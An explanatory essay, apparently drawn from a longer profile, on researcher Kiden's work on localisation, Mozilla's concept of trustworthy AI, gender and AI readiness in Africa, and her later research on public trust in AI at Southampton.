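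Her last step was to recognise that no single design suits every place, which makes that job harder. She described people who drive buses or work in the fields, live in cities or villages, and speak English or only a local language. Variety helps these people but complicates security, because each local version also has to be tested and repaired.

Kiden closed by quoting the computer scientist Mark Weiser, who wrote in 1991 that "the most profound technologies are those that disappear." This ideal suits the nuns' Prayer Companion, but it suits devices in public places less well, because people forget to update a device they no longer notice and passers-by cannot object to one they never saw.

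### Adapting one product for many places

Kiden returned to local differences on 31 August 2021, when she hosted an online discussion with Solana Larsen, the editor of Mozilla's *Internet Health Report*. The discussion was the second in a series of OpenDoTT studio sessions, and the panellists were Peiying Mo and Zibi Braniecki. It covered two terms that people often confuse. *Internationalisation* means building a product so that others can adapt it to different languages and places. *Localisation* means making those adaptations for a particular group.

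OpenDoTT's summary of the session compares internationalisation to a universal plug adaptor, which saves a traveller from worrying about each country's sockets. Software can do some of this work by rule, such as converting a date from the Jewish calendar to another one. People have to translate the text, and users don't see most of that effort. Firefox's interface contains more than 10,000 pieces of text. At two minutes each, translating them all would take one person more than 330 hours, or about nine working weeks, not including time to check the translations.

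An invented example shows the difference between internationalisation and localisation. Suppose a community fridge in Nairobi breaks down at seven in the morning and sends its volunteers a warning. To internationalise the message, a programmer keeps its wording separate from the code and stores the time in a neutral form that the software can display in different ways. Someone who knows the volunteers then localises the message by rewriting the time. Swahili speakers traditionally count the hours from dawn, so seven in the morning is "hour one", and a word-for-word translation of "seven o'clock" would mean one in the afternoon. Rewriting the time this way meets the session's test for localisation, which was whether something particular in the product changes for a particular group of users.

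Localisation is still narrower than what Kiden means by co-design. It adapts a product that is already finished or planned, so even a flawless Swahili warning doesn't help volunteers who would rather have had a phone call. In the webinar she had defined co-design as developing something with a group instead of for it, which allows the group to say that it wants a different product or none.

The distinction suggests a way to reconcile local variety with security. Makers in different places could share underlying software, which specialists would repair once for everyone. Each community could still choose the object's language, form and location. However, everyone would then depend on whoever maintained the shared software.

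## AI in Kiden's work: gender and readiness in Africa

Kiden did her main work on AI outside the two Mozilla fellowships. She wrote a paper on gender and AI in Africa under a separate fellowship while she was at OpenDoTT, and joined an AI research group after the programme ended. But Mozilla was turning to AI in the same years, and its concept of "trustworthy AI" has much in common with OpenDoTT's concept of trusted devices.

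### Trustworthy AI and trusted devices

Mozilla released the final version of its white paper *Creating Trustworthy AI* in December 2020. In the announcement, Mozilla called the paper an action plan and said that its yearly spending of $20 million or more on movement-building now focused on trustworthy AI. *Creating Trustworthy AI* defines the term as AI that is "demonstrably worthy of trust" and that takes account of accountability, agency, and individual and collective well-being. The word "demonstrably" puts the burden of proof on whoever makes the system. A working definition in Mozilla's plans for 2020 also named privacy and transparency, and covered how people deploy a system and what results from it.

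*Accelerating Progress Toward Trustworthy AI*, Mozilla's 2024 update by Surman, Bdeir and colleagues, explains the two main terms, agency and accountability. Agency means users regain control over their experience online, with privacy and transparency. Accountability means companies answer for the harm their AI does through discrimination, abuse of data or unsafe practices. If a lender's software turned down a woman for a loan, for example, agency would let her find out which data the lender used and correct them. Accountability would make the lender answer for the software if it was turning down women in general.

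The update also gives openness a much larger role. The 2020 paper already included the complaint that a few large companies controlled AI. By 2024 Surman and colleagues had come to believe open-source software and a competitive market were essential to agency and accountability, because closed models shut out independent researchers and regulators. Some AI companies objected that publishing powerful models was a security risk. Surman and colleagues replied in the update that people can abuse closed models too. That is true, but it doesn't show which kind is riskier. They also conceded that open source will not solve all of AI's problems.

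OpenDoTT's stated aim was an Internet of Things that was "more open, secure and trustworthy", in the words of the launch announcement by Hill. A more exact test came from the Trustable Technology mark, a label for connected devices that Mozilla supported. ThingsCon, a network of IoT practitioners and later an OpenDoTT partner, launched it in 2018. Thomas and Bihr, in *Trustable Technology Trustmark*, describe their work on the label as affiliated with OpenDoTT. According to The Next Web (2018), it judged a device on five things:

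- privacy and data practices
- transparency about what the device does
- security
- stability, including how long the device should last
- openness of the device and of the manufacturer's processes

Most of this fits Mozilla's idea of trustworthy AI, and openness was a criterion for the label well before Mozilla made it central to its account of AI. Stability has no obvious counterpart in Mozilla's definition. It matters more for a physical object, which somebody has to repair or throw away.

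Mozilla's definition is broader because it also covers collective well-being. The label's five tests mostly concern a device's users and buyers, so a camera above a community fridge could pass them all and still keep some visitors away.

Whether Kiden's OpenDoTT research counts as work on AI depends on how broadly one defines the term. Mozilla's white paper applies it to everything from algorithms and automation to machine learning, and lists smart home devices and wearables, which were two of OpenDoTT's five subjects. Under that definition, even a temperature alarm for a community fridge might qualify, though few people would call it AI. In its 2020 announcement, Mozilla named Sylvie Delacroix, Deborah Raj and Neema Iyer as examples of fellows and awardees whose work concerned AI. Since the list was not complete, Kiden's absence is only weak evidence that she worked mainly on other things.

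### The paper on gender and AI

Mozilla's white paper states that many of its examples come from the European Union and the United States. Kiden's paper, published about six weeks earlier, was about Africa. She wrote it as part of the Regional Academic Network on IT Policy (RANITP), under a fellowship from Research ICT Africa, which had previously hosted her as a Mozilla fellow. Research ICT Africa's biography of her lists her as a RANITP and OpenDoTT fellow at the same time.

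The network began in January 2017 with studies of cloud computing in government, according to Research ICT Africa's *Regional Academic Network on IT Policy (RANITP)*. Its members included the University of Dundee's art college and CIPIT, a technology law centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi. In 2019 it turned to AI, with fellows Grace Mutung'u working on digital identity, Arthur Gwagwa on ethics, Raymond Onuoha on data protection and Kiden on gender. Microsoft sponsored the network. It sells cloud and AI services, so it had a commercial interest in how ready African governments were to buy them, but there is no sign that it influenced what Kiden wrote.

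*Gender and artificial intelligence readiness in Africa* (Kiden, 2020) is a 17-page working paper that Research ICT Africa published in Cape Town on 4 November 2020. In the subtitle, Kiden asks whether new technology can "address an unequal playing field".

Research ICT Africa had planned a study of gender and AI for some time. After an African internet governance meeting in Khartoum, where an all-male panel discussed AI, Chair announced that the organisation would produce a series of case studies on AI, starting with gender. Chair thought AI could harm women if developers left them out when designing systems, or if companies automated low-paid work that women mostly do. Chair also wanted baseline studies of how much AI Africa was using, and warned against another "pink phone", presumably meaning a product that companies restyle for women without asking what they need.

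Kiden heard similar concerns at the UN's Internet Governance Forum in November 2019, where she wrote up a session on AI in Africa. Her Digital Watch report, *Artificial intelligence in Africa* (2019), records only what others said. Robert Kirkpatrick of UN Global Pulse distinguished the misuse of AI from "missed uses", the benefits that people lose because they are unprepared. An audience member said that social norms held back even women with the skills, and limited their power over what gets designed.

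Alex Klepel, a Mozilla employee, was also on the panel and described Common Voice, a project that collects speech recordings so that machines can learn how real people talk. It had published 2,400 hours in 17 languages with a core team of six, while by his figures more than 1,700 people worked on Amazon's Alexa. Common Voice was one link between Mozilla's AI work and the subject of Kiden's RANITP fellowship, but her role in the session was to report on it.

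### What "readiness" leaves out

The best-known measure of readiness at the time was the Government AI Readiness Index, which the consultancy Oxford Insights created in 2017. According to CIPIT, it covers 194 countries and territories and assesses how prepared their governments are to use AI in public services. Africa and the Asia-Pacific region scored lowest in 2019.

A national score of this kind can hide large differences between people. For example, a health ministry that used AI to book clinic appointments through a website would look readier for AI. But a woman without a phone or money for data would be no better off, and could be worse off if the clinic stopped taking bookings in person. This is why it is useful to consider readiness together with gender, as Kiden does.

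The index may also underestimate African governments. In *Case Studies of AI Policy Development in Africa*, Okolo, Nyamwaya and colleagues (2024) surveyed existing readiness assessments and concluded that they do not fully capture African states' progress. Both criticisms can be right, because a government may be doing more than its score suggests while few of the benefits reach women.

### The missing data

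Research ICT Africa's website describes Kiden's paper as a policy brief, which makes it easy to confuse with the organisation's Policy Brief 5, *An African perspective on gender and artificial intelligence needs African data*. Sey and Ahmed (2020) wrote Policy Brief 5 on a similar subject, but for a different project, AI4D, on AI and economic development. They argue that algorithms learn from existing data, which have historically left out women and other marginalised groups. AI trained on such data can repeat old biases or create new ones.

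According to the abstract of *An African Perspective on Gender and Artificial Intelligence Needs African Data*, Africa has little or no separate data for women and men on digital access, skills and participation in the digital economy, compared with other regions. Meanwhile, governments were under pressure to adopt AI quickly.

A hypothetical lending app assesses 1,000 applicants, 800 men and 200 women. It judges 95% of the men correctly but only 70% of the women, which makes 760 correct decisions about men and 140 about women. The lender can truthfully report that the app is 90% accurate, and the women's error rate, six times the men's, will stay hidden unless the lender records the results separately. Research ICT Africa later studied AI in financial technology in South Africa, Kenya, Nigeria and Ghana and found, according to Digital Watch's *A gender perspective on the use of artificial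 intelligence in Africa’s fintech*, that a "tech bro culture" hindered women from taking part in the industry.

Sey and Ahmed recommend that governments collect separate figures for women and men on who receives and uses AI systems and with what results. They also want research on how AI affects women and men from different backgrounds, and a critical look at whether foreign data are relevant locally.

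Their first recommendation would reveal the lending app's problem, but more data would not automatically fix it. Dibbassey reports in *Why gender-inclusive AI matters for Africa* that 31% of African women were online in 2024, compared with 43% of men. Assuming equal numbers of women and men, about 42% of Africans online were women. A developer using online data could weight women's records to count for half of the total, but those records would still come only from women who are online. Women who are offline probably differ from them in income, education and where they live.

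Collecting more data about women also puts their privacy at risk. *Women experience privacy differently* (2026) argues that AI's privacy violations disproportionately affect women. A lender could reduce the risk by publishing totals for women and men instead of individual records, although someone would still have to record each applicant's gender. The figures still seem worth collecting, because without them women have little chance of proving that a system treats them unfairly.

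### What has changed since 2020

African countries have more AI policies than they did, but about 34 countries, well over half the continent, still have no AI policy or roadmap, according to Tech Labari's *State of AI Policy in Africa 2025* (2025). Malatji's *Bridging the AI divide in sub-Saharan Africa* (2026) gives 2024 scores on the readiness index of 53.94 for Mauritius, 52.91 for South Africa and 43.32 for Uganda, Kiden's home country. Stimson Center's *Needs and Wants* reports that only four African countries exceed the global average and that policy often treats gender as an afterthought.

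Some of the baseline evidence that Chair had asked for now exists. The Global Center on AI Governance runs an index of countries' commitments to responsible AI that covers 41 African countries, and in 2024 it led readiness assessments for UNESCO in nine.

Progress is harder to see in employment. A 2021 survey cited in Pollicy's *Pivots Perseverances Pleasures* (2022) put women at 29% of Africa's AI workforce. Dibbassey more recently gave a range of 23–30% for the technology workforce. The two figures cannot show a trend because they measure different groups, but neither is close to half.

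Dibbassey also reports that women are 47% of Africa's graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Many of them therefore seem not to go on to technology jobs after university, as the speaker in Kiden's 2019 report might have expected. Part of the difference may come from what they study, since biology graduates are less likely than computer science graduates to look for software jobs. Still, the figures suggest that training more women would not be enough unless employers also hired and promoted them.

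Rules on data are also incomplete. CIPIT (2026) examined how Africa's continental frameworks deal with gender when people collect, label and manage data for AI. The frameworks contain relevant principles but lack common requirements that would help developers apply them. The gaps CIPIT identifies include how to make datasets representative, how to consider gender in impact assessments, and who takes part in decisions about classification. For instance, a framework might include the principle that data should be fair to women, but not specify how many women a lender should include or what the lender should do if it cannot find enough.

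Dibbassey argues that closing the gaps depends on using existing strategies more deliberately, instead of writing new ones. This seems right for countries that already have a strategy, and CIPIT's findings suggest where they could start. The argument is less useful for the roughly 34 countries without a strategy.

### Trust and public participation at Southampton

Kiden became a postdoctoral researcher in trustworthy AI systems at the University of Southampton, working with RAI UK and the Citizen-Centric AI Systems (CCAIS) research group. She studies how the public can understand and trust future AI. Her university profile uses the term "non-expert" users for these people, with a note that "knowledge-holders" would be better. The second term fits the volunteers in her community fridge work, who knew far more than she did about sharing food.

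Kiden leads *AI Otherwise*, a CCAIS study of personal AI assistants that received ethics approval in November 2024. One of its methods is story completion, in which researchers write the beginning of a story and participants continue it. This lets people describe an assistant going wrong, or a character refusing to use it, without knowing how the technology works, but their stories may draw as much on films as on their own lives. Another method uses "provotypes", prototypes designed to provoke a reaction. Kiden had also used storyboards and prototypes in her work on the fridge.

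Kiden has also moved further into policy. She is the first of 25 authors on *Responsible AI Governance* (Kiden, Stahl and colleagues, 2024), a response to a UN report on governing AI. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, written evidence to the UK Parliament, Kiden, Yazdanpanah and colleagues recommend discussing regulation while people are still forming an idea and designing a system, when intervention is likely to work best. *Before the Tech Bit* had made a similar point about community projects, but the later work has so many co-authors that it is impossible to say how much of it reflects Kiden's own experience.

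Kiden gave oral evidence to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights on 29 October 2025, according to CCAIS (2026). She said that AI could threaten human rights, for example when officials use it to assess the age of asylum seekers, and that developers must deal with bias in data before they deploy a system. She called for co-design with the public and more investment in public engagement and AI literacy. Co-design would be difficult in her asylum example, because asylum seekers depend on the government's decision and may not feel free to criticise its software.

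Kiden also told the committee that responsibility for failures should be considered at each stage, from design and training to deployment. In her 2020 talk on connected devices, she mainly asked specialists to take the burden of security off users. Dividing responsibility by stage is more precise and makes it harder for a developer and the organisation using a system to blame each other.
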